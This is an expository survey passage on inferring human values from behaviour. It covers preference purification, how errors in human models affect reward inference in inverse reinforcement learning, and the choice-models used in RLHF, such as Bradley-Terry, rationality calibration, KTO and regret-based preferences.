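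The same objection applies to correcting decision weights. A person who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance may choose as if the chance were 5%, but she does not believe that it is. Infante and colleagues would accept the correction as a way to make untidy data fit a convenient model, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what she really wanted.

Defenders of purification reply that it does not require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes how well a person reasons from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An observer can then look for a consistent version of her preferences without assuming that some hidden reasoner already holds it. This answers the psychological objection, but consistency requires only that the mug have a single price and does not determine what that price is.

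*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes the dispute as a choice between two principles. The first is that what is good for a person should not depend on irrelevant context, and the second is that her own choices should decide what is good for her. When her choices depend on irrelevant context, a value learner cannot fully satisfy both principles.

An assistant could explain a suspected bias to a person and see whether she changes her mind. The statistician Leonard Savage tested his own choices in a similar way. He first preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. These choices violated his own theory, so he redescribed the gambles as tickets in a lottery, reversed the second preference and said that he had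 corrected an error. Infante and colleagues argue that he could have reflected differently and reversed the first preference instead. An assistant that treats considered choices as authoritative therefore also makes a normative assumption, though many people would accept that assumption about themselves.

### Values that do not form a single ranking

A deeper objection is that preferences may be the wrong thing to look for. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that representing values with a utility function ignores the possibility that some of them have no common scale. The office worker may eat with a colleague out of loyalty. Assigning a high reward to those lunches would predict her behaviour, but an assistant could not learn from it what loyalty requires after the colleague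 changes jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, instead of maximising anyone's preferences.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the problem of scale more formally. Suppose the café is better for her friendships and food from home is better for her savings, and she has no rate of exchange between the two. If an experiment makes her choose, she has to express a preference she doesn't have. She might first rule out the options that are worse on both counts, then settle the rest by something minor, such as the length of the queue. Her choices would look inconsistent to an observer who fits one reward function, even though she has made no mistake.

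An observer can partly test whether she is indifferent between the two options or unable to compare them. A 50-cent discount at the café should make her favour it if she is indifferent, but may leave her just as torn if she cannot compare them. Random error makes the two cases harder to tell apart, so the test would take many repetitions.

Defenders of preferences can reply that she chooses something every day, and that her choices show how she settles the conflict in practice. This is compatible with Bernheim's account, in which people weigh the different parts of their lives only when a decision requires it, perhaps differently each time. If standards for a role replace preferences, someone still has to decide what the standards are, and people disagree about those too. But if she has no ranking of friendship against savings, more data about her lunches will not reveal one, and an assistant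 would do better to present the choice and let her make it.

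## How errors in the human model affect the inferred values

Behaviour alone cannot reveal how a person chooses, so an observer has to assume a human model, which will differ somewhat from how she really chooses. Statisticians call this difference misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody will ever remove it completely outside very narrow settings. Misspecification may be acceptable if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. But if a small error can reverse the conclusion about what she values, improving human models may be of little use until they are nearly perfect. Researchers have found support for both possibilities.

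### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan and colleagues represent each bias as a change to one part of the Bellman equation, V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]. A parameter sets the strength of the bias:

| Part of the equation | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value over actions | Random error | An average replaces the maximum, with weights proportional to exp(β × value) |
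| Probabilities P | Illusion of control | She raises each probability to the power n and rescales |
| Probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | She multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescales |
| Reward R | Loss aversion | A gain of R counts as log(1 + R), and a loss of the same size as −c × log(1 + R) |
| Reward plus later value | Focus on peaks | The best single moment counts instead of the total |
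| Discount factor γ | Short-sightedness | She uses a smaller γ, or looks only h steps ahead |

For example, suppose an action works 80% of the time. Someone with an illusion of control and n = 2 believes that it works 94% of the time, because the model squares 0.8 and 0.2 and rescales the results to sum to 1. The loss-aversion row comes from prospect theory but leaves out its decision weights. Chan and colleagues also tested a form of hyperbolic discounting.

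They simulated people with each bias. The main test used 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each. Three of the states had a reward, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 actions and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so computational approximations could not explain any errors.

### Why biased behaviour can be more informative

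When the observer knew the type and strength of the bias, it inferred rewards better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias type except loss aversion. The results were similar in a small gridworld with slippery ice and holes.

Rational people often act the same way under many different rewards, as a driving simulation shows. A driver wants to keep up her speed while merging into the right lane, which has two slower cars in it. An observer tries to infer how much she cares about speed, given four equally likely levels. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars at every level. One who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same if she cares little about speed, but goes off the road to overtake the car in front if she cares a lot.

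Identifying the right level with certainty would provide 1.39 units of information (the natural log of four). The far-sighted driver's behaviour provided 0.004, the five-step driver's 0.56 and the three-step driver's 0.70. The figure for the five-step driver is almost exactly what one would expect if the driving separated one level from the other three, and the figure for the three-step driver is almost exactly what one would expect if it separated the levels into two pairs.

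Random errors can be informative for the same reason. A rational office worker who prefers soup to salad always takes the soup, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 2. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she takes it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 2, so an observer can infer from how often she errs how much better the soup is. But the observer must already know β, because choices alone reveal only the product of β and the reward R. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from people's biases requires a precise model of them.

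### Assuming the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues then had the observer treat every simulated person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The observer's inferences were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The score was the negative log of the probability given to the true reward function, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. With 64 equally likely candidates, the prior scores 4.2, while an observer that gives the true candidate a probability of one in 10,000 scores 9.2.

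In the gridworld, for example, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't see a larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer assumes she considered both, so it infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid the worst errors. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than the Boltzmann observer. So did an observer who modelled short-sightedness as a low discount factor when the person planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse. This is encouraging because experiments establish the direction of a bias more reliably than its size in one person. But each simulated person had only one bias, and an observer of real people would also have to work out which biases matter.

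### Two theorems about small errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the human model guarantees a small error in the reward. Write π* for how the person really chooses and π̃ for the assumed model. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ π*(a) × log[π*(a) / π̃(a)]

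If the office worker buys lunch on 80% of days and the model predicts 73%, D is 0.013. If the model is exactly right, D is zero.

Their first theorem is negative. It applies when actions can vary continuously, like the setting of a thermostat. For any assumed model, any record of behaviour and any positive number ε, there is a possible person for whom D is below ε in every situation and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the record, but for whom

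‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × max ‖θ − θ′‖²

θ* denotes the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. The error therefore exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidates.

The proof relies on a person with an odd bias towards the exact actions that were recorded. Suppose the office worker sets the thermostat to 24.137°C, and people who like a cold office are unusually likely to choose settings within a millionth of a degree of that number. The range is so narrow that this bias barely changes their behaviour overall. But her setting falls inside it, so she probably likes the cold, while an observer who doesn't know about the bias will infer that she likes warmth. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, since the bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

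Their second theorem is positive and concerns the average over possible records:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of D

D is averaged over the situations the person encounters, at her true reward. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every action, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. This rules out flat stretches and second peaks.

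With plenty of data, the inferred parameters θ̃ are those that give the person's actions the highest average log-probability under the assumed model. The true parameters give an average log-probability exactly D below that of a perfect prediction, so θ̃ can improve on it by at most D. Because of the curvature, moving a distance x away from θ̃ lowers the average log-probability by at least cx²/2. The distance x between θ̃ and the true parameters must therefore satisfy cx²/2 ≤ D.

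The bound is on the squared error, so halving the bound on the error itself requires cutting D to a quarter. Improving the model enough to lower the bound also doesn't always reduce the actual error. The bound depends on c as well. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better option. This is 0.25 for an even choice but about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the guarantee is weak if some candidates involve strong preferences. Log-concavity can also fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a grid in which going up is the best move if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

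For a wrong discount factor, they prove that the average D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, this comes to 80. Even a model that assigned a one-in-a-million probability to an action the person always takes would have a D of only about 14. The formula therefore guarantees almost nothing in this case, so evidence that ordinary errors are harmless has to come from experiments.

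### Lunar Lander with human data

In simulations, Hong and colleagues found that errors in the inferred reward grew gradually as the simulated person's beliefs or discount factor moved away from the assumed ones. They then used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game described earlier, with the horizontal position of the landing pad as the unknown reward parameter. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-center.

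The team trained a network to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. The observer's model mixed this network with a nearly optimal pilot. As the network's share of the mixture increased, the error in the inferred position fell in all three versions of the game, and small model errors never caused large reward errors.

This is the most direct evidence that a better model of real people improves inference, but it is limited because the observer had to infer only one number and the models improved by moving straight towards the policy that Hong and colleagues had defined as the truth. A researcher who adds loss aversion to a human model can't be sure that the change brings the model closer to how people actually make decisions.

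### When two reward functions are close

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues assume one reward function fits best, when several usually fit equally well, and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. They also reject squared distance as a measure of error. Multiplying every reward by ten produces a large distance even though the best policy stays the same. If the rewards are tiny, flipping their signs reverses every preference but produces only a small distance.

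They use a measure called STARC, which works as follows:

1. Remove differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as a bonus for arriving somewhere that is taken back on leaving. Among all the equivalent versions of a reward function, keep the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide the result by its length, so that its scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

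For a single choice, the first step simply subtracts the average reward. The table compares the two measures for the rewards of café lunch, food from home and no lunch:

| True rewards | Inferred rewards | Squared distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 20, 10, 0 | 405 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.0008 | 1 |

A STARC distance of 0 means two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.7 apart. If an assistant pursues the inferred rewards, a small distance limits how much the person can lose, measured as a share of the gap between her best and worst possible policies.

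By this measure, no human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, such as the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a distance below 1, however closely it matches the person's behaviour. If the office worker takes soup on 50.1% of days and a small error makes this 49.9%, the inferred ranking reverses. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because adding 100 to the reward for each option makes both rewards large but leaves the difference between them tiny.

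If she really is almost indifferent, such a reversal hardly hurts her. It is still the worst possible error under STARC, which measures loss relative to what is at stake. But choices close to 50:50 can also mean that β is low and she cares a great deal, in which case the reversal would hurt her a lot. The theorem doesn't cover an observer who knows that the difference between the options exceeds some minimum.

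For other human models too, the guarantees any observer can give depend on how error is measured. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies the person described earlier, whose choices improve with practice. It proves that an observer who always guesses that her favourite option is the one she chose last will lose in total at most one unit more than she loses while learning. But no method can guarantee that the error in the whole inferred reward function shrinks.

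### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one, the observer can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 in any setting where actions affect what happens next. This applies to optimal and Boltzmann choice, and to most other human models with exponential discounting.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. The office worker can go to an evening class, which brings one reward tonight and another next month, or stay at home, which is worth 0. Her real monthly discount factor is 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.95. She goes 73% of the time, so with β = 1 the observer infers that the class is worth 1 to her overall. Three explanations that fit equally well are:

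| Explanation | Reward tonight | Reward next month | Value at 0.95 | Value at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She mildly enjoys the class | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| She dislikes it but gains from it later | −37 | 40 | 1 | −1 |
| She loves it but pays for it later | 39 | −40 | 1 | 3 |

If the assistant adopts the second explanation and then plans with her real discount factor, it will cancel a class she wants to attend. Using 0.95 throughout doesn't remove the problem. Someone with rewards of 37 tonight and −40 next month would attend under her real discount factor, because the class is worth 37 − 36 = 1. At 0.95 it is worth −1, so her true rewards and the inferred ones would lead to different decisions about the class.

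For rewards that fit her behaviour at a discount factor of 0.95, the value at 0.90 is 1 − 0.05 × (next month's reward), which is negative only if next month's reward is above 20. If the observer had assumed 0.91 instead of 0.95, next month's reward would have to be above 100. A smaller error in the discount factor therefore needs larger hidden rewards to reverse the conclusion, but if there is no limit on those rewards, any error can reverse it.

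Wrong beliefs about the results of actions cause a similar problem. Suppose the floor is slippery, so a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each result has the same average as −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, so the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first gives 1 for a step to the right and the second gives −1. An observer who is wrong about how slippery the person thinks the floor is can't tell which reward function she has.

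By contrast, a wrong β does no harm under the Boltzmann model if β is constant, because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

### Options the person did not consider

Observers can also be wrong about which options a person chose from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she did not notice a cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

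The error can even lead the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the office worker prefers cheap sandwiches, but only those at $6 and $7 are left, and she takes the $6 one. The robot starts with even odds on whether she prefers cheap or expensive sandwiches and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The reward equals minus the price if she prefers cheap sandwiches and the price if she prefers expensive ones. If the robot knows which sandwiches were left, it gives a probability of 73% that she prefers cheap ones. If it instead assumes she could have had one for $3, $4, $5 or $6, the probability falls to 5%, because she seems to have picked the most expensive option. Adding the $7 sandwich to the assumed options raises the probability only to 12%.

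Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. The table shows the average reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong options, compared with a robot that knew the right ones. A negative number means the error happened to help.

| Options the robot assumes | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Some of hers, including the best | 0.04 |
| All of hers and some extra ones, but she has the best | −0.04 |
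| Some of hers and some extra ones, but she has the best | −0.001 |
| All of hers and some extra ones, including a better one | 0.23 |
| Some of hers and some extra ones, including a better one | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most of these errors did not change what the robot did. The last row includes a few very large losses, up to 24.7. That row covers the only situation in which the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list.

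Random lists of options may understate the problem. In a separate test, simulated people considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, although the best route avoided both the lava and that square. The robot inferred that they preferred their long route through lava, and it lost 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a person has too many options rather than too few, and reverting to a safe default when the person does something the robot's model had ruled out. The sandwich example supports including the options she has, but shows that this may not be enough. Asking her directly, "Did you see the $3 sandwiches?", would help more.

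### Errors that more data cannot correct

If the human model is right, more data usually brings the observer closer to the person's true reward function. If it is wrong, there may be no reward function that fits the person's behaviour in every situation, and the best fit depends on which situations the observer saw. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this problem in the training of language models. Developers fit a reward function to people's judgements of a language model's early answers, then train the language model to earn more reward, which changes its answers. The reward function may not be the best fit for the new answers, even if the developers had unlimited judgements of the old ones.

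More data also won't correct the error that comes from pooling the choices of a majority with mild preferences and a minority with strong ones, as in the earlier example of the two chatbot answers. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that the resulting harm has no upper limit. If 70% of people slightly prefer option A, a single reward function fitted to everyone's choices can favour A no matter how strongly the other 30% dislike it.

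### When a better human model should help

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they concern different situations. In the gridworld experiments of Hong and colleagues, the only unknown was the reward for reaching the goal, which had to lie between 1 and 4. Errors in the discount factor could only change the inferred reward gradually. Skalse and Abate allow every state and action to have any reward, so a tiny error can combine with huge rewards that cancel out in the observed behaviour. They also study what an observer can guarantee in the worst case, while the positive theorem is about the average over possible records.

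In the evening class example, if the observer knows that next month's reward lies between −10 and 10, the class is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 at her real discount factor, and the mistake cannot change its sign. Knowing what things cost, or seeing her in a second setting with a different delay, would narrow the possible rewards further. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is still included.

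A better-validated human model is therefore most likely to help when only a few rewards are unknown, other evidence limits how large they can be, and the assistant will act in situations like those the observer saw. If the results of Chan and colleagues carry over to people, adding a type of bias that the old model lacked should help more than adjusting the strength of one it already had. Adding present bias to a model of the office worker's lunch choices might meet all these conditions, but using the same model to infer how she values her career, her health and her friends would not, because too many rewards would be unknown.

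A human model that predicts choices better can still lead to worse inferences about what people want. This happened in the example from Milli and Dragan because the prior over wants was wrong. Researchers can test a proposed improvement by simulating people with known rewards who choose according to several plausible human models. They can then infer the rewards with the old and new models and compare how much reward an assistant would lose with each. If the new model does better only when the simulated people follow it exactly, its advantage may disappear with real people.

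### Keeping uncertainty when no model fits

Averaging over several human models protects an observer only if at least one of them is roughly right. Otherwise, an observer using Bayes' rule will still favour the least bad model and may become very confident in it.

One safeguard is to include a model in which the person chooses at random, so her behaviour is no evidence of what she wants. Suppose the office worker buys lunch on five of ten days. The near-rational model from the first section, in which she does what she prefers on 95% of days, gives any particular sequence with five purchases a probability of about 0.0000002, whichever option she prefers. The random model gives it 0.001. Even if the observer initially gives the random model a probability of only 1%, the record raises it to 98%, and the observer's beliefs about what she wants return almost to the prior.

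This works only when the other models fit badly. If she buys lunch on eight of the ten days, the near-rational model gives that record a probability of 0.0017 assuming she prefers the lunch, which is higher than the probability under random choice. The observer will then be confident that she prefers it, even if she is giving in to temptation. Only a human model that includes temptation, or evidence such as her stated wish to save, can correct that error.

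*Supervised Reward Inference* proposes training a system to map behaviour directly to rewards, using tasks where the rewards are known, instead of relying on an explicit human model. This avoids choosing a formula for people's mistakes, but it still assumes that people behave similarly in tasks where their rewards are unknown.

An assistant can also use the rewards it infers cautiously. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that penalise actions where the estimated reward is less trustworthy, so that the system has less reason to exploit errors. It lists how such errors grow during optimisation among the field's most important open problems. In the evening class example, all three explanations predict that she will usually attend, so an assistant can safely remind her when the class starts. Their predictions differ on whether she would want a longer course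 with more benefit later, so the assistant should ask her before booking one.

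## Better human models in training from human feedback

Training language models is probably the most important use of value learning today. Developers first train a model to predict text, and usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next, they show annotators a prompt with two of the model's answers and ask which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

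### One β for every judgement

The reward model needs a human model, and the standard one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the Boltzmann model for two options with β = 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, so an answer that 73% of annotators prefer to another ends up scoring 1 point higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, fits the same formula without a separate reward model.

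Fixing β at 1 is harmless if β is constant, but the formula then assigns the same reliability to a rested annotator comparing two soup recipes and a tired one comparing two proofs.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) lists the well-known systems that rely on this assumption, including the language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind described in 2022. Those 2022 descriptions are weak evidence about how the companies train models now.

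### A different β for each kind of feedback

People can also teach a machine by demonstrating a task or by pressing a stop button, and they may be better at one than the other. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β separately for each kind of feedback. They gave a person a known goal, recorded the feedback, and chose the β that made that feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer unknown goals.

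In their simulations, overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the office worker likes soup better than salad by 1 but picks the salad once by mistake. If the observer starts with even odds and assumes β = 5, the probability that she prefers soup falls to 0.7%. With β = 0.5 it falls only to 38%, which a few more lunches can correct. A wrong β mattered in the simulations because the learner received only five pieces of feedback and chose from a fixed list of candidate rewards, so it could do little to compensate by rescaling the rewards.

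Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β improved the inferred rewards for people who were short-sighted or who focused on the best moment, though often not to the level of a learner given the correct bias. It did not help for optimists. No single β described their behaviour across different goals, and when the bias was extreme, no reward function fitted their behaviour well.

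In the test on real people, seven participants moved around a grid with slippery controls. Fitting β helped with their demonstrations, which the controls made difficult, but made little difference for comparisons, which they found easy. The benefit was especially large when the computer could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it learned to request comparisons. Calibrating β this way requires people to adopt a goal they are given, which is easier in a grid than when judging essays.

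### Lowering β for suspect judgements

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one comparison to the next. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β drops to one half and k sets how abruptly it drops. In the larger experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which makes the formula close to a switch. A choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

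D depends on both the question and the answer the annotator chose. When a question tempts most people into an error, an annotator who avoids it gives especially useful feedback. When Horter and colleagues based β on the question alone, the benefit disappeared.

They used two sets of multiple-choice questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 cases on 29 biases, after the team excluded stereotyping. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They also tried other ratios. The table shows how often the language model answered new CogBias questions correctly after this training. Before it, the model answered 42.4% correctly.

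| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β lowered for suspect choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than 1. On BRU, at three to one, 49.2% of answers were correct with the varying β, compared with 9% to 10% for the alternatives. That was 8.3 points better than the untrained model, but the test had only 21 questions, so the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

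These effects are large, but no annotator produced the labels. Every pair contained one answer known to be right and one known to be biased, so a judge that could spot the bias could also spot the right answer. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. On CogBias, the team had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where they were consistently wrong. The alternatives tested were fixed or random values of β, so the experiment does not show how much human labels would add to the judge's verdicts.

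### Discounting a judgement or modelling the bias

Lowering β makes a choice count for less, but it does not represent how the bias affected the choice. Suppose annotators tend to favour answers that sound confident, and they compare one such answer with a plain one. A model of this bias could add 2 to the confident answer's score in each comparison. The table shows the inferred advantage of the confident answer in this invented case. In the middle column, choices of the confident answer get a β of 0.05 and choices of the plain one get 0.95.

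| Annotators who choose the confident answer | β fixed at 1 | β lowered | Bias modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | +1.1 | −2.5 | −0.9 |
| 90% | +2.2 | −1.2 | +0.2 |

If 75% choose the confident answer, both corrections rate the plain one higher. If 90% do, the bias explains only part of the majority, and the third method rates the confident answer slightly higher. The second still rates the plain answer higher, because it gives the majority's choices almost no weight. Discounting works well when a suspect choice is almost always wrong, as in the data of Horter and colleagues, but less well when a biased annotator may also be right.

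Modelling the bias requires knowing its size. *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates systematic biases for each annotator, but comparisons determine these only up to an offset common to all annotators. If one annotator gives long answers a bonus of 3 and another gives them 1, researchers can infer the difference of 2 from the data, but not whether the shared part is a bias or longer answers are better. Someone must therefore specify in advance which features count as quality. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem implies the same requirement for any value learner.

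An annotator may also answer without having a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this often happens with complex, value-laden questions, and that developers should check for it before they model differences between people. Setting β low can discard such an answer, but no value of β can make it evidence of what the annotator wants.

### Learning the shortcuts people use

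None of these methods specifies how an annotator weighs the features of an answer. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, learn this from each person's comparisons. In their model, a person first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or noting only whether it passes a threshold, then combines the edited features into a total for each option and compares the totals.

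They derive the model from five axioms about H(x, y), the probability of choosing x over y:

1. Complementarity: the order of presentation does not matter, so H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x).
2. Weak transitivity: H(x, y) and H(y, z) together determine H(x, z), through some continuous function.
3. Codomain span: for any x and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is an option y for which H(x, y) equals it.
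4. Noninteractive compositionality: the effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both.
5. Conditionally interactive compositionality: the fourth axiom holds except for a few "context" features, which may alter how the person treats the others.

The first three axioms imply that every option has a single score and that H depends only on the difference between scores. With the Bradley-Terry curve, someone who picks x over y 73% of the time and y over z 73% of the time must pick x over z 88% of the time. Adding the fourth axiom makes the score a sum of one curve per feature. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth lets the curves depend on the context features.

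The application is deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. In two earlier studies, 15 and 40 participants had made such choices from facts such as the years of life a transplant would add and the number of dependents. Cousins and colleagues also simulated five people who followed shortcuts that participants in other research had described. They fitted a model to 70% of each person's choices and predicted the rest:

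| Model | Study 1 | Study 2 | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion, with response times | 89% | 88% | not tested |
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model performs about as well as logistic regression, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a fixed weight for each feature. Its 12-point lead over the table's Bradley-Terry entry in the second study is therefore not good evidence that people used shortcuts. The clearest gain is for the simulated people, who were designed to use shortcuts.

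With real people, the model's advantage is that someone can inspect the result. One participant's curves showed that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and that added years of life counted only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression missed both patterns. But the model builds these patterns into the score without distinguishing values from simplifications. The participant may believe that one child matters as much as three, or she may have simplified to save effort. A sensible next step would be to show her the curve and ask. The axioms also rule out circular preferences, and therefore some of the comparison effects that Peterson and colleagues' networks may have detected.

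### A training objective shaped by prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory's value function instead of from the probability of a choice. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a verdict of good or bad on single answers. For each one it computes r, the log of how many times more likely the model is to produce that answer than it was before training. It compares r with a reference point z₀, roughly the average shift over the model's answers, and maximises

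value = λ_D × σ(c[r − z₀]) for good answers, and λ_U × σ(c[z₀ − r]) for bad ones

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and c controls how fast the value levels off. The S-shaped curve replaces the original power function, which made training unstable. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out decision weights because people never see the probabilities of a language model's answers.

Loss aversion is mostly absent too. The weights on good and bad answers, λ_D and λ_U, both default to 1. After adjusting for the number of each, the recommended settings weight good answers up to 1.5 times as heavily as bad ones. Only the reference point and a value function that flattens for both gains and losses remain from prospect theory.

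Models with 1 to 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO as with DPO, or better, even though KTO learns from a simpler signal. In one test, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for DPO. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score to 49.5%, and making the value function linear lowered it to 42.0%.

None of this is evidence that annotators judge text as prospect theory predicts. Mathematics problems have right answers that don't depend on anyone's attitude to losses, and the feedback in that test was synthetic. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on human psychology. Because the curve flattens, examples that conflict strongly with what the model has learned have little effect on training, and many of those examples are mislabelled. They also write that a value function for money gambles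 is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

The follow-up, *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), adds prospect theory's distortion of probabilities to KTO, DPO and a third method. Models trained this way on existing data matched ones trained on newly generated answers, and training ran up to six times faster. The follow-up has the same limitation as the earlier work, since its results are about trained models rather than annotators.

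KTO also bears on whether developers use validated cognitive models. Several researchers at Contextual AI, a company that builds language models, helped develop and publish the method, which starts from a well-tested theory. But experimenters validated that theory on gambles, and the parts KTO keeps have not been validated on judgements of text.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The regret model of Knox and colleagues does have evidence from people. It concerns tasks with many steps, where annotators compare two short clips of behaviour. The standard model adds up the reward within each clip and applies the Boltzmann formula to the totals. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

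regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

V(s) is the highest total reward available from state s, and Q(s, a) is the highest available after taking action a there. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the van wastes two steps and must then retrace them. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

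The standard model can also lose information about the goal. If every step earned +1 instead of −1, each two-step total would rise by 4 and the model would predict the same choices, even though the best plan would now be to drive around for ever. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always reveal which plans are best, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes cannot.

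The researchers taught participants the rules and payoffs of a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons between pairs of clips from 50 of them. On held-out comparisons, the regret model gave people's choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed. Both models produced reward functions that led to near-optimal driving when trained on large samples, but the regret model did so more often on small ones. The team had selected some of the clips specifically to help the summed-reward model, whose reward functions otherwise led to worse driving than chance.

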